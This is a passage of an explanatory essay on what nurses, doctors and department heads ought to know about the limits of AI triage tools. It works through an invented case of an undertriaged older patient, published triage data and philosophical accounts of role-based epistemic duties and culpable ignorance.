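# The duty of clinicians and other professionals to know the limits of AI decision support, with triage as the example

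## Triage tools, professional roles and the duty to know

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it within minutes of a patient's arrival, and a nurse usually decides. Some hospitals now give that nurse a triage tool, which is software that suggests an urgency level or flags a patient for faster care, while a clinician makes the decision. Such a tool works better for some patients than for others, and people's knowledge of its weaknesses changes after it goes into use. Patients expect doctors and nurses to know things that other people need not know, as clients do of lawyers and passengers do of pilots. How far that expectation reaches when software supplies part of the judgement is a question for ethics, law and the daily running of hospitals.

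In an invented case, a 79-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with her daughter. She has felt weak for two days, and her daughter says she is "not herself". Her temperature and blood pressure are unremarkable. Her heart rate is 84, but she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The triage tool rates her at level 4 of 5, a low urgency. The triage nurse accepts the rating and asks her to wait. The emergency doctor, who picks the next patient from a screen that shows the levels, sees two younger people first. Two months earlier, the tool's maker had warned on its customer website that the software tends to rate patients over 75 with vague complaints as less urgent than they are, but neither the nurse nor the doctor has seen the warning.

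What should the nurse and the doctor each have known, and why? The nurse works with the tool all day, while the doctor never opens it and only reads the number it produces. Neither of them chose it or has ever had a reason to visit the maker's website. How things turn out for the woman doesn't help answer the question, because whether she has a serious infection or just slept badly doesn't change what either of them knew.

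Patients like her are common, and some are very ill. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* cites earlier studies in which 6 to 13 per cent of patients with nonspecific complaints died within 30 days. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* notes that an older person's vital signs may be normal even in serious disease.

### The five levels

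According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94 per cent of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to triage patients. Two emergency physicians devised the scale in 1998, and the association now owns it. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order and stops early if the patient is plainly in danger.

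| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention at once | Severe allergic reaction, cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, and likely to need more than one type of resource | Blood tests and a chest X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, and likely to need one type of resource | Stitches for a simple cut |
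| 5 | Stable, and likely to need none | A repeat prescription |

The last question is a check on the others. If an adult at level 3, 4 or 5 has a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92 per cent, the nurse reconsiders the level.

Suppose the nurse in the invented case had worked without software. The woman needs no immediate rescue, so she is not a level 1. She is a level 2 if "not herself" means new confusion, and the handbook tells nurses to assume that confusion is new when they don't know the patient's history. If she is only weak, the nurse would still probably expect blood tests and a heart tracing, which count as two resources and make her a level 3. Her heart rate would cause no concern at the final check, but the handbook warns that age and medicines can blunt the body's normal responses, and tells nurses to consider the patient's medicines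 when reading vital signs. So even without the maker's warning, the nurse had some reason to doubt a level 4 rating.

The Emergency Nurses Association intends the scale for nurses with experience of both emergency nursing and triage. To use the scale's algorithm, they must already have the judgement to recognise instability and foresee what a patient will need. The association says that training courses only partly make up for a newcomer's lack of experience.

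Unlike the ESI, the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester systems tie each level to a time within which a doctor should see the patient. Hong Kong's public hospitals have five categories, with targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. If a patient who belongs in category 3 is placed in category 4, the target is an hour and a half longer.

### Two ways of being wrong

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, and overtriage means rating the patient as more urgent. Undertriage harms the patient, who may deteriorate in the waiting room. Overtriage mostly harms other people, because it takes beds and staff from those who need them sooner. A department could eliminate undertriage by rating every patient at level 1, the most urgent level, but staff could then no longer use the ratings to decide whom to treat first.

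Two measures capture this trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of high-acuity patients (those who need care at once or very soon) that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of all other patients that it leaves unflagged. Both can also be calculated for nurses using a paper scale, as Nguyen (2026) did for one Boston hospital in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*. The records covered 22,443 visits by people aged 75 to 79. In 2,442 of these, the patient died in hospital or reached intensive care within a day of arrival. Nurses had put 2,186 of those patients at level 1 or 2, a sensitivity of 89.5 per cent, and had undertriaged the other 256. In the remaining 20,001 visits, neither outcome occurred, and nurses had put 10,460 of them at levels 3 to 5, a specificity of 52.3 per cent.

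A triage level can mislead someone who reads it without considering the patient's age. In the same counts, about 2.4 per cent of people aged 75 to 79 whom the nurses had put at levels 3 to 5 died or went to intensive care, compared with about 0.8 per cent of adults under 65 at those levels.

Whether older patients suffer more undertriage depends on whether it is counted per gravely ill patient or per visit. The handbook treats people over 65 as at increased risk, but Nguyen found that nurses had undertriaged 11.1 per cent of gravely ill patients aged 80 and over, compared with 14.0 per cent of those under 65. Because grave illness is much more common at 80, undertriage still occurred in 1.42 per cent of visits by the oldest patients and only 0.55 per cent of visits by the younger adults. These figures come from one hospital, and admission to intensive care depends partly on what treatment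 a patient wants, so they are best taken as a caution against quoting either rate alone.

Triage tools are also hard to assess because nobody has settled what the correct triage level is. In *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the plan for a study in seven Swiss emergency departments, Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues point out that most research either asks experts what the level should have been or looks at what happened to the patient later. Experts disagree, and they often judge with hindsight. Judging by later events misses urgent cases such as a patient with a kidney stone, who is in no danger of dying but is in too much pain to be left waiting. A claim that a tool is "90 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless one knows how its makers determined the correct level.

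### How a tool arrives at a level

Most triage tools before chatbots learned from past hospital records. Developers gave a program many thousands of old visits, each with the facts available at triage and the outcome, and the program searched for combinations of facts that tended to go with bad outcomes. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) did this with a national American survey of visits from 2007 to 2015. The study trained four kinds of model on a random 70 per cent of the adult visits, using age and other demographic facts, vital signs, the main complaint and existing illnesses.

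TriageGO is a working product of this kind. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied it in three emergency departments of one American health system. The software takes in the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. From these it calculates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If the probability of intensive care, death or surgery passes a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it suggests level 3, 4 or 5, based on the probability of admission. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language, and the nurse may choose another level.

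The tool in the invented case is not a real product, but suppose that it works along these lines. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list do not include medicines, so the tool would treat a heart rate held down by a beta-blocker as an ordinary heart rate. The patient's age and medical problems may make up for some of this. There is also no obvious place to enter the daughter's remark. The output can be misread too. On the ESI, a 4 from a nurse means "stable, will probably need one type of resource", while a 4 from this software means, roughly, "unlikely to need admission". The two will often agree, but a doctor who reads the number off a screen can't tell which meaning applies. The missing inputs and the ambiguous score are both examples of a limitation, which is a condition under which a tool's output is less reliable, or means something other than the user takes it to mean.

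Suggestions of this kind change what happens to patients. In the departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 per cent after the tool came in. They count this as a gain in efficiency, since hospitals can treat such patients quickly in a separate stream. Four of the eight authors list a post at the companies Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer. A larger low-urgency group is good if its patients belong there, but it also makes any systematic error in assigning them more harmful.

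Some developers train a model to predict the triage level that clinicians assigned, rather than what later happened to the patient. The Swiss researchers plan to train their first model this way. Such a model can learn past nurses' mistakes along with their skill, which is one reason the researchers also plan to compare it with the judgement of experts who watch triage as it happens.

Some triage tools are built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and work from text. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* observes that older tools need their facts in fixed fields, whereas much of what a hospital writes down is free prose. A language model can read the nurse's note directly, including remarks such as "daughter says not herself". In the simplest version, the developers add instructions to the note, and the model assigns a triage level using patterns it learned in its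 general training. The output may rest on an outdated rule or on a plausible but false reason that the model has invented, which is usually called a hallucination.

One remedy is to give the model reliable material before it answers. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong, January 2026) describes a system that first searches Hong Kong's triage guidelines and a store of 3,000 past visits for passages that resemble the new note. The model then receives these passages with the note and suggests a triage level. In a test at one hospital, this brought the suggestions closer to those of senior nurses.

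The two families of tool therefore go wrong in different ways, and a nurse who has learned to watch for the faults of one is poorly prepared for the other. A nurse using a tool trained on records should ask whose records they were and what the fixed fields leave out. With a language model, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* warns that phrasing and details with no clinical meaning may influence the advice. The usual direction of error may also differ, since Hong, Crowder and colleagues report in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies, that generative tools lean towards overtriage.

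### Three things "should have known" can mean

A professional role is a social position, such as doctor, nurse or lawyer, that carries recognised tasks, powers and standards. A triage nurse sorts arrivals, has the power to decide who waits, and must meet the standards of training and experience that go with both. An epistemic duty is a duty about what a person knows, believes or finds out, rather than how they act on it. A role-based epistemic duty is one that a person has because of a professional role. The daughter in the waiting room has no duty to know how the software handles 79-year-olds. If the nurse has that duty, it comes from the job, but why a job would create such a duty needs an argument.

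People who say that the nurse "should have known" may be making any of three complaints. They may mean that she lacked knowledge that anyone at that desk must have. This is a duty to know, and it concerns what she knew when the patient walked in, however hard she had tried beforehand. They may instead mean that she should have looked. This is a duty to find out, and it concerns what she did in the weeks before, such as whether she read notices, asked colleagues or wondered if the tool had changed. Or they may mean that, given what she already knew about old people and beta-blockers, she should not have accepted the 4 when she was at the desk. In that case, she failed to act well on what she knew.

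Small changes to the story show that trying to find out, knowing and acting well are separate. Suppose the nurse had checked every channel her hospital told her to check, and the warning was in none of them. She would have done what she could to find out and still not known. If she never checked anything, but a colleague happened to mention the warning over lunch, she would know by luck and would still have neglected to find out. If she had read the warning that morning and sent the woman to a chair anyway, she would have acted badly despite knowing about the tool's fault. And if she had never heard of the warning, but moved the woman up to level 2 because something about her seemed off, she would have acted well without knowing about the fault.

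The duty to know differs from a duty to find out. It sets a standard for holding a role, and a person can fall short of it without being at fault. A charge nurse deciding who can run triage tonight needs to be sure of what each person knows now. Someone who studied hard and still can't recognise a patient at level 1 should not be at the desk, even though no one would call her negligent. Since nobody can come to know something simply by deciding to, "she ought to know" could be read as short for "she ought to have found out". That reading has some merit when the question is blame, but the charge nurse's decision depends on what the person knows, however hard she tried to learn it.

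Medicine has long explicitly required clinicians to find things out. According to the front matter of the ESI handbook, research and regulation often change the accepted standard of care, and a clinician who considers a drug is responsible for reading the package insert and looking up the latest advice on doses and precautions, especially when the drug is new or seldom used. This is a publisher's disclaimer, so it can't establish a duty by itself, but it describes a familiar practice. Nurses aren't expected to memorize every current dose, but they have to know when and where to look one up. A triage tool has no package insert at the bedside, and the number on the screen looks no different after a warning about the tool is issued.

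Several questions about the nurse and the doctor remain. Why might their roles oblige them to know a fact about software when the patient's daughter has no such obligation? If they ought to have known, are they to blame for not knowing, or is whoever left the warning on a website? How well do researchers understand where these tools fail, and how much of that does a nurse need to understand, compared with an engineer? How often must she check for updates? If she had read the warning, should she have overruled the tool for this woman, or for every patient over 75 who feels weak? Hospitals, makers and regulators could each have done some of the work of getting the warning to the triage desk. Court rulings and professional codes have begun to address these questions, for lawyers as well as doctors.

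## How a professional role creates a duty to know

The triage nurse in the invented case had not seen the maker's warning. If she should still have known about it, the reason can't be the evidence she had. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg looks for the reason in what other people have a right to expect of her.

### What others may expect

According to Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, a person should have known a fact when she doesn't know it, other people legitimately expect something of her as a knower, and she could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact. A legitimate expectation is something others are entitled to demand of a person, not just something they predict. The daughter in the waiting room may predict that the nurse will be in a hurry, but she isn't entitled to demand it. She is entitled to demand that the nurse can recognise a patient in danger.

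People can expect someone to know a fact without knowing it themselves. *Should have known* allows for cases in which they expect someone to have taken a certain kind of care that would have led her to the knowledge. A customer may expect a pharmacist to have checked whether two drugs interact without knowing whether they do. The 79-year-old woman has probably never heard of the triage tool, but she can still expect the person who decides how long she waits to have checked how far that decision can be trusted.

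Goldberg thinks that few people will dispute these conditions. He defends the claim that a person can meet all three even when her evidence at the time gave her no way to know. Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* retells a later example of Goldberg's about a lawyer called Minh. Minh spent most of a year studying the law relevant to a lawsuit, and by the end he was fully up to date. Another year has passed, and a colleague he trusts has assured him that this area of law, which seldom changes, hasn't changed since. The colleague is wrong. Minh has reasoned well from his evidence, but his client may still complain, because a client is entitled to expect a lawyer to check for changes even when nothing suggests that there have been any.

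The nurse could easily be in Minh's position. If she had trained on the tool in the spring, seen it work well, and heard from a colleague that nothing had changed, her trust in it would fit her evidence, but the patient would still have grounds for complaint. Minh could have looked up the law, but Goldberg also accepts that a person may fall short when she had no reasonable way of finding out, which is much harder to believe.

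He names two main sources of legitimate expectations. One is a social practice with roles, such as medicine or law, in which others are entitled to expect certain things of whoever takes up a role. He calls these practice-generated entitlements. They come from the standards of the practice, not from what is usual in it. Most footballers run fast, for example, but the rules of football don't require it, so the rules give nobody grounds to complain about a slow player.

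The other source is morality and the general standards by which people judge one another's beliefs. In his 2018 book *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg says that people are entitled to expect everyone to form beliefs in reliable ways and to notice when those beliefs don't fit together, because everyone depends on others for information. Roles add further expectations. The head of an academic department should know its policies, and someone whose household keeps notes on the fridge should read them before going shopping. In the waiting room, anyone who hears the daughter say that her mother is "not herself", even a porter or another visitor, should take the remark seriously. Only people with a clinical role should also know that new confusion can put a patient at level 2.

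*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Simion, 2024) illustrates Goldberg's view with a doctor who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, unaware of the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. Patients may expect doctors to keep up with research in their field. The example doesn't settle whether that expectation extends to triage software, because a notice on a software company's website isn't medical research in the ordinary sense.

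### From reliance to duty

An argument that starts from patients' dependence on clinicians can close this gap.

1. Patients in an emergency department must rely on clinicians to judge who can safely wait.
2. Hospitals and the health professions invite patients to rely on them for this judgement.
3. When a triage tool's rating enters into the judgement, using the tool is part of triage.
4. When people must rely on practitioners and have been invited to do so, they may legitimately expect those practitioners to know what doing the work safely requires.
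5. So patients may legitimately expect clinicians to know what safe use of the tool requires.

If this is right, then by Goldberg's conditions a clinician who lacks that knowledge should have had it.

The easiest of these claims to defend is that patients must rely on clinicians. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, traces medical practitioners' authority to their skill in medical enquiry and their access to the evidence and resources it needs. Triage adds a difficulty, because a patient's place in the queue depends on how ill the others are, and she can't examine them. She does have some evidence that the staff lack. A dermatologist told Popowicz to forget about the new mattress he suspected of causing his rash, but Popowicz's own account leaves room for patients to supply facts and reasons, with the practitioner guiding them on what those are worth. The daughter's remark is evidence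 of this kind, but she can't tell whether the software took it into account, so she still depends on the nurse.

Emergency staff have a duty to know the faults of their triage tool, probably less because the hospital invites patients to rely on them than because it has taken over an urgent decision that patients can neither make nor easily take elsewhere. Reliance alone doesn't create such a duty. If a man on a train asks a stranger about his chest pain and acts on the answer, the stranger still has no duty to be up to date in cardiology. A hospital does invite reliance, through its "Emergency" sign and its staff's titles and uniforms. But one could object that it invites people to trust its staff, not its software, or that a patient who arrives unconscious has accepted no invitation. Suppose also that the hospital put up a second sign, saying that its staff didn't know the tool's faults.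 Patients would be better informed but would still have nowhere else to go, and it is hard to believe that the sign would release the staff from finding out.

The premise that using the tool is part of triage is less obvious. Clinicians needn't understand many of the machines in a hospital, such as the heating system. A doctor who reads a blood potassium result needn't know how the laboratory's analyser works either, but she ought to know that a damaged sample can make the level look too high. The triage tool is more like the analyser than the heating because its output changes a judgement that the clinician has to make. The nurse can override the suggestion, so the final rating is hers. If a department let software set the triage level with no nurse involved, the premise would no longer hold for the nurse, and patients would have to place their expectations on whoever ran the system.

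The argument's moral force depends on the fourth premise. *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* (Benton, 2016) quotes a passage from Goldberg that offers one defence of it. Goldberg argues that people's dealings with one another as sources of information make practical sense only if their expectations of each other are legitimate. Those dealings do make sense, so the expectations are legitimate. This is plausible for expectations of general competence, but it doesn't extend to expectations about software. The woman would be sensible to go to the emergency department even if she had no right to expect anything about the triage tool, because staying at home would be worse.

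A more direct defence is that anyone who takes over a decision on which another person's safety depends owes that person reasonable care, which includes learning when the tools used to make the decision can mislead. This doesn't require a special morality for professionals. Moreau notes in *Morality and Role Obligations* that moral theorists usually think of morality as what people owe one another simply as people, regardless of any existing relationship. Someone who holds that view can accept this duty of care and say that the role determines who has taken over which decisions. The role still makes a practical difference, because without it the nurse would not owe this patient any knowledge of triage software.

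Even if we grant every premise, the conclusion is ambiguous, because patients who expect "clinicians" to know may mean each clinician or the department as a whole. Suppose the department had read the warning and told its nurses never to put a patient over 75 with a vague complaint below level 3. A nurse could then handle such patients safely without knowing why the rule existed. *Should have known* briefly raises this problem with an example of bins that needed emptying but that no sanitation worker had seen. Goldberg says it is tempting to accuse the Sanitation Department itself, but he leaves the question of group knowledge open. For triage, the argument supports a duty on the department to have the knowledge somewhere and ensure that it informs the decision. Each clinician then has a duty to know what her own part in the decision requires.

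### Whether the duty depends on accepting the role

Feldman uses the term "role oughts" for what a person ought to do because of a role or position. For instance, teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if they can't. He contrasts role oughts with obligations that a person would be to blame for failing to meet, which he thinks cover only what she can control. He wanted to explain how people can have duties about belief when they can't choose their beliefs at will, and he treated being a believer as a role with its own standards.

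Goldberg regards Feldman's role oughts as a special case of his own account. A role ought describes what it takes to perform a role well, so a triage nurse who falls short of it performs her role poorly. On Goldberg's account, she has also let down someone who was entitled to more and can therefore complain. Feldman is also stricter about what counts as a duty concerning belief. In a passage Simion quotes, he says that whether to look for new evidence is a prudential or moral question, not strictly an epistemic one. By that standard, if the nurse was wrong not to check for warnings, the wrong was moral, though the patient has no reason to care how it is classified.

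Neither account settles how a person comes to be bound by a role. In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. As Simmons reports the definition, the role's function determines what the obligation contains, and the obligation gets its force from the role. Hardimon had in mind roles as different as citizen, sister and bus driver. He attacked what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, and that obligations nobody signed on for are doubtful at best. He thought this view left out something vital even about jobs. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), Simmons replied that a version of the standard view is true, and that this is why it is standard.

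The triage nurse did agree to take on her role, so both philosophers can accept that she has obligations as a nurse. They would explain differently how those obligations came to include the software, which may have arrived years after she was hired. If a role's obligations depend on its function, which for her is sorting patients by urgency, then what she needs to know changes when the department changes the means of sorting. Someone who thinks that obligations come from agreement has to say that she agreed to a job whose tools would change. That is believable for nursing, where new drugs and devices arrive all the time, but she didn't agree to become a software tester, and her employer can't make software testing her duty by calling it triage.

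Whether a nurse chose her job matters more when the hospital moves her at short notice. Managers might send a ward nurse to the triage desk on a night when half the staff are ill, though she has never used the tool and did not ask to. Patients may still expect her to be careful and to say what she doesn't know. But it would be unreasonable to expect her to know the tool's weak points that night, so that responsibility falls on the managers who sent her. Accepting a role therefore seems to affect how much of the duty falls on a particular person, while the patient's need determines what somebody at the hospital has to know.

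A third view bases role duties on a person's attachment to the role. Sciaraffa argues that someone who identifies with her role has a weighty reason to perform its duties, because doing so gives her life meaning and lets her determine its course. The duties are then no longer imposed on her from outside. Many nurses identify with their role in this way, which may explain why they resent a tool they had no say in. Identification alone would be too weak a basis for the duty, since a patient still has a claim on a nurse who is only there for the pay. Sciaraffa argues that identification and the principle of fair play together create a moral duty.

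Staff have a duty to know a tool's faults even if they did not choose it. Airline pilots don't choose which aircraft their company buys, but passengers still expect them to know how its autopilot behaves. In triage, the patient had even less say in the choice of tool than the nurse, and the nurse's rating decides how long the patient waits. The nurse can fairly complain about her employer, though, because the hospital controls her training time, her access to the maker's website and the number of patients she must see in an hour. An employer who imposes a tool and withholds the means of understanding it makes the nurse's duty harder to meet, and takes on more of that duty itself.

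### Aims, norms and predictions

Benton doubts that a social practice can support as much as Goldberg claims. His example is Professor X, who reviews papers for academic journals and always sends in her reports within a week. Editors who know this reasonably expect her next report within a week. If it comes late, she has missed her own aim, but she has broken no rule and wronged nobody. So a practice can have aims as standards without having norms that bind anyone. Benton acknowledges that Goldberg means normative expectations, not mere predictions, but he asks what makes an expectation normative.

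Whether a stated aim is also a norm is a serious question for triage tools, because hospitals express many aims about them. A department might announce that it wants staff to be "familiar with the tool's limitations". This is a norm if the charge nurse would take a nurse who isn't familiar with them off the triage desk, and only an aim if that nurse could keep running triage without anyone minding. Observing colleagues can show which of the two the department has, but not which it ought to have.

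The argument from reliance gives a better answer. Professor X's editors can chase her or ask someone else, and she never took on anything that had to be done within a week. The nurse has taken charge of a decision that the patient can't check, and an error may leave the patient untreated for hours. These facts would justify requiring the nurse to have knowledge that bears on safety, but no other knowledge, even if the hospital had never announced a requirement. If nurses at one hospital happen to know how developers trained their tool, patients may come to predict that the nurses will know this, but they aren't entitled to it.

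### When the nurse could not have known

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has an obligation she cannot fulfil. Bradley (2024) lists several recent defenders and quotes another philosopher who calls the principle widely accepted. The principle appears to rule out the harder half of Goldberg's view, because the nurse would have had no obligation to know about the warning if she had no reasonable way of learning about it.

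Goldberg answers that the "should" in "should have known" often marks what others rightly expect of a person, and he sees no reason to limit those expectations to what she can do. He also rejects the limit because it would rule out cases he considers clear examples. This second argument will persuade only people who already share his judgement of those cases. Feldman's comparison with debt is more helpful. A borrower with no money still owes the mortgage payment, and the bank still has not received it.

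Ordinary speech may contain both ideas. MindBlog's *How ought exceeds but implies can* (2017) reports a study which proposed that "ought" has two functions. It describes people's responsibilities, which can exceed their abilities, and it encourages people to fulfil them, which is worthwhile only when they can. Two behavioural experiments supported the proposal. Such experiments show how people use a word and can't prove what anyone's obligations are, but the distinction fits the triage desk. A charge nurse who says "whoever sits here ought to know this" is describing the responsibilities of the post. Saying it to encourage a nurse who has no means of finding out would be pointless.

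One of Benton's objections suggests how the nurse may have a choice after all. When people assert something false, others may rightly say "you should have known", although nobody can know a falsehood. Benton counts this against Goldberg, because there may have been no evidence for the speaker to have had. But the speaker could have met the expectation by not making the assertion. Similarly, a nurse who can't find out how the tool treats older patients can decline to rely on its ratings for them, or tell the charge nurse that she doesn't know. Her duty then amounts to knowing enough or else not proceeding as if she did.

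Patients may expect clinicians to have knowledge that exists and that their role should bring to them, but they can't reasonably expect a nurse to discover new faults in the software while she is working. If nobody, including the maker, had discovered the tool's fault, no nurse could have known about it or had any reason to doubt the tool. Goldberg treats whether a person deserves blame for falling short of a legitimate expectation as a separate question.

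### When the usual standard is poor

If custom decides what others are entitled to expect of a professional, patients are entitled to expect almost nothing in a department where nobody reads notices about the triage tool and everyone routinely accepts its ratings. As the custom gets worse, they are entitled to even less.

Simion supports this objection with a graver example. In a society where people share information about most things but not about sexual assault, existing practice would give nobody grounds to expect others to listen to victims. A society where people habitually disbelieve victims would be worse still, because its practice would create an expectation that people disbelieve them. Simion concludes that Goldberg's account lets bad social norms determine what people ought to believe.

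According to a reviewer of *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg considers a practice legitimate if it is ongoing or recognised, has widely acknowledged standards and has met no serious challenge. The expectations it supports must also help people to form reliable beliefs, a condition the careless department would fail. The reviewer objects that this reasoning is circular, because Goldberg uses what others may expect of people to explain why they ought to form beliefs reliably, then uses reliability to decide which expectations count.

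The conditions are also hard to apply to anything new. Widely acknowledged standards for nurses who work with triage software may not yet exist, so if software-assisted triage is a separate practice, patients could expect very little from it. It seems more accurate to treat the software as a new instrument in an old practice. Triage already has established standards, and looking up an unfamiliar drug is a precedent for learning about an unfamiliar tool.

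Clinicians' duties can survive Simion's objection because the argument from reliance starts from what a patient needs from the people who have taken charge of her safety, not from custom. If a department customarily ignores warnings, its patients have a further ground for complaint. This reply depends on expectations having a source in morality as well as in social practice, and Simion notes that Goldberg himself has more recently hinted at a moral source. The reply also avoids the reviewer's circularity problem. Goldberg was trying to explain why anyone ought to form beliefs reliably, whereas the case for clinicians can assume that a correct triage level is better than an incorrect one.

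### Whether missing knowledge spoils a belief

Goldberg also holds that evidence a person should have had can weaken her justification for a belief, even if she never gets it. Philosophers call this normative defeat. Suppose, for illustration, that on the nurse's information there is a 95 per cent chance that the woman can safely wait, and that the warning would have lowered this to 85 per cent. On Goldberg's principle, the nurse's belief can be no better justified than it is on the evidence she has, or than it would be with the warning added. Her belief is therefore only as well justified as an 85 per cent chance would make it, although she has never seen the warning.

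Benton points out that if the warning's existence had already lowered her justification, reading it would not lower it further. This is strange, because reading bad news about the tool surely ought to make a difference. Goldberg could say that her justification falls partly when the warning appears and further when she reads it, but he would then have to say how much it falls each time.

Benton also argues that a person can fail to know something she should have known and still know what she infers. A teacher who miscounts her class can still know that she has enough handouts. In another example, someone is sitting in a pub with her friend Blake and has an unread text message that says Blake is in the park. Perhaps she ought to have read it, but she still knows where Blake is. Benton takes such cases to show that we can't tell when missing evidence matters without first asking what the person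 knows, and that explaining knowledge by the absence of such evidence is therefore circular.

Matheson proposes a way to describe the fault that assumes less. He calls a belief robustly justified when it fits the person's evidence and she gathered that evidence responsibly. Minh's belief about the law fits his evidence, but it isn't robustly justified if he ought to have checked. *Against normative defeat* (2021) argues against the whole idea of normative defeat. Goldberg (2021), in *Normative expectations in epistemology*, still prefers normative defeat but says that he can't claim to have vindicated it.

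The duty of clinicians doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. The nurse's belief that the patient could wait may have been justified by all the information she had, but the patient could still have been entitled to a nurse who knew more. Failing to find out is also still different from making poor use of what one has found. Simion illustrates this with two detectives, one who barely searches a crime scene and one who finds conclusive evidence against his friend and refuses to believe it.

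### The nurse, the doctor and the department head

In the invented case, the work of three people, including the head of the department, affected how long the woman waited. Each of them dealt with the tool differently.

The nurse accepted the rating for this patient. She needed to know when to double-check a rating, and "over 75 with a vague complaint" is one of those conditions. The patient may also expect her to read whatever the department sends her about the tool and to ask when something about it puzzles her. A duty to search the maker's website is harder to defend if the hospital never told her about it. But the beta-blocker gave her a reason to doubt the rating even without any notice.

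The doctor used the tool indirectly, because he chose his next patient from a list that it had helped to put in order, so its fault affected his decision too. *Knowledge and Assertion* discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. In Lackey's view, the oncologist's expertise gives her duties to fulfil before she states a diagnosis, which may include reviewing the test results herself. An emergency doctor can't re-triage the whole waiting room before each patient, and departments divide the work so that he doesn't have to. But he needs to know that software may have suggested the triage number on his screen, what a 4 means when it has, and that a low-urgency rating is weaker evidence for some groups of patients. He can reasonably leave the details of each notice to others, as long as he knows someone is reading them.

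The department head saw neither the patient nor the rating, so patients can't expect her to know this woman's heart rate or medicines. She is more like Goldberg's academic head, who ought to know the department's policies. She should know which tools her staff use, who receives the makers' warnings and whether those warnings reach the triage desk. If she didn't know that a warning had been on the website for two months, she may also not have known that nobody was checking the site. That second gap matters more, because the nurses would miss the next warning too.

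The patient was still entitled to have someone at the desk question the triage score of 4, and nobody did. It may be less fair to blame the nurse, though, since she lacked knowledge her role required largely because someone else had not done her job.

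## When a professional's ignorance is blameworthy

A nurse can lack knowledge that patients are entitled to expect of her without being to blame for lacking it. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) describes a doctor who doesn't know about a side effect reported in a medical journal's supplement. She ought to have known about it, but her nurse accidentally threw the supplement away before the doctor saw it, so her ignorance isn't culpable.

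Ignorance usually excuses people. Miller (2019), in *Ignorance and Blame*, contrasts two hosts who put arsenic in someone's tea, each believing it is sugar. The first host, whose sugar somebody secretly swapped for arsenic, is blameless. The second, who keeps sugar and arsenic on the same shelf in unlabelled jars, is to blame for the poisoning. Both have the same false belief, so the difference must lie in how they came to hold it.

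### The doctor who had not read the journal

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Holly Smith's article "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In one of her cases, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyes. He doesn't know the danger because he has failed to read a medical journal that described it. Testing Treatments' *A tragic epidemic of blindness in babies* links a real outbreak of blindness between 1942 and 1954 to the way hospitals gave premature babies oxygen.

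Smith distinguishes three stages that occur in a fixed order. First, the doctor leaves the journal unread. Smith calls this a benighting act, meaning an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of something they will later need to know. He then remains ignorant, perhaps for months. Finally, he gives the oxygen, which is an unwitting wrongful act because it harms the baby and he has no idea that it will. At that moment he is trying to help and is aware of no reason to stop. If he is to blame for anything, the explanation has to begin with his failure to read the journal.

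A clinician isn't always to blame for leaving a journal unread. It depends on whether he spent that week treating casualties from a train crash, say, or threw the journal aside because research bored him. The same goes for a nurse who has missed a notice about a triage tool. Whether she is to blame for what she later did at the desk depends on whether she was to blame for missing the notice. Some philosophers argue that this kind of blame is much harder to establish than most people suppose.

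### How far back blame has to go

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the argument comes from a 1997 paper by Michael Zimmerman, and Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have since defended versions of it. Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. She has the blood type wrong because she didn't double-check the patient's chart just before the operation, which standard practice requires.

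1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for the ignorance. The surgeon thought she was ordering the right blood, so everything depends on whether that mistake was her fault.
2. Nobody can choose at will what to believe. If the mistake was her fault, it must be because of something she did or failed to do earlier, and here that is her failure to check the chart.
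3. The same rule applies to that failure. If it never crossed her mind to check the chart, she was ignorant once more, and she is to blame only if she is to blame for that further ignorance.
4. Perhaps she is a forgetful person and should have asked a colleague to remind her. But if this didn't occur to her either, we have to go back another step.
5. The search can end in blame only when it reaches something that she knew to be wrong, all things considered, at the moment she did it.

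Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia, and Rosen concludes that blame can begin only with an akratic act. He and Zimmerman also require the judgement to be conscious. On their view, a surgeon who knows that surgeons should check charts but doesn't think of it that morning counts as ignorant.

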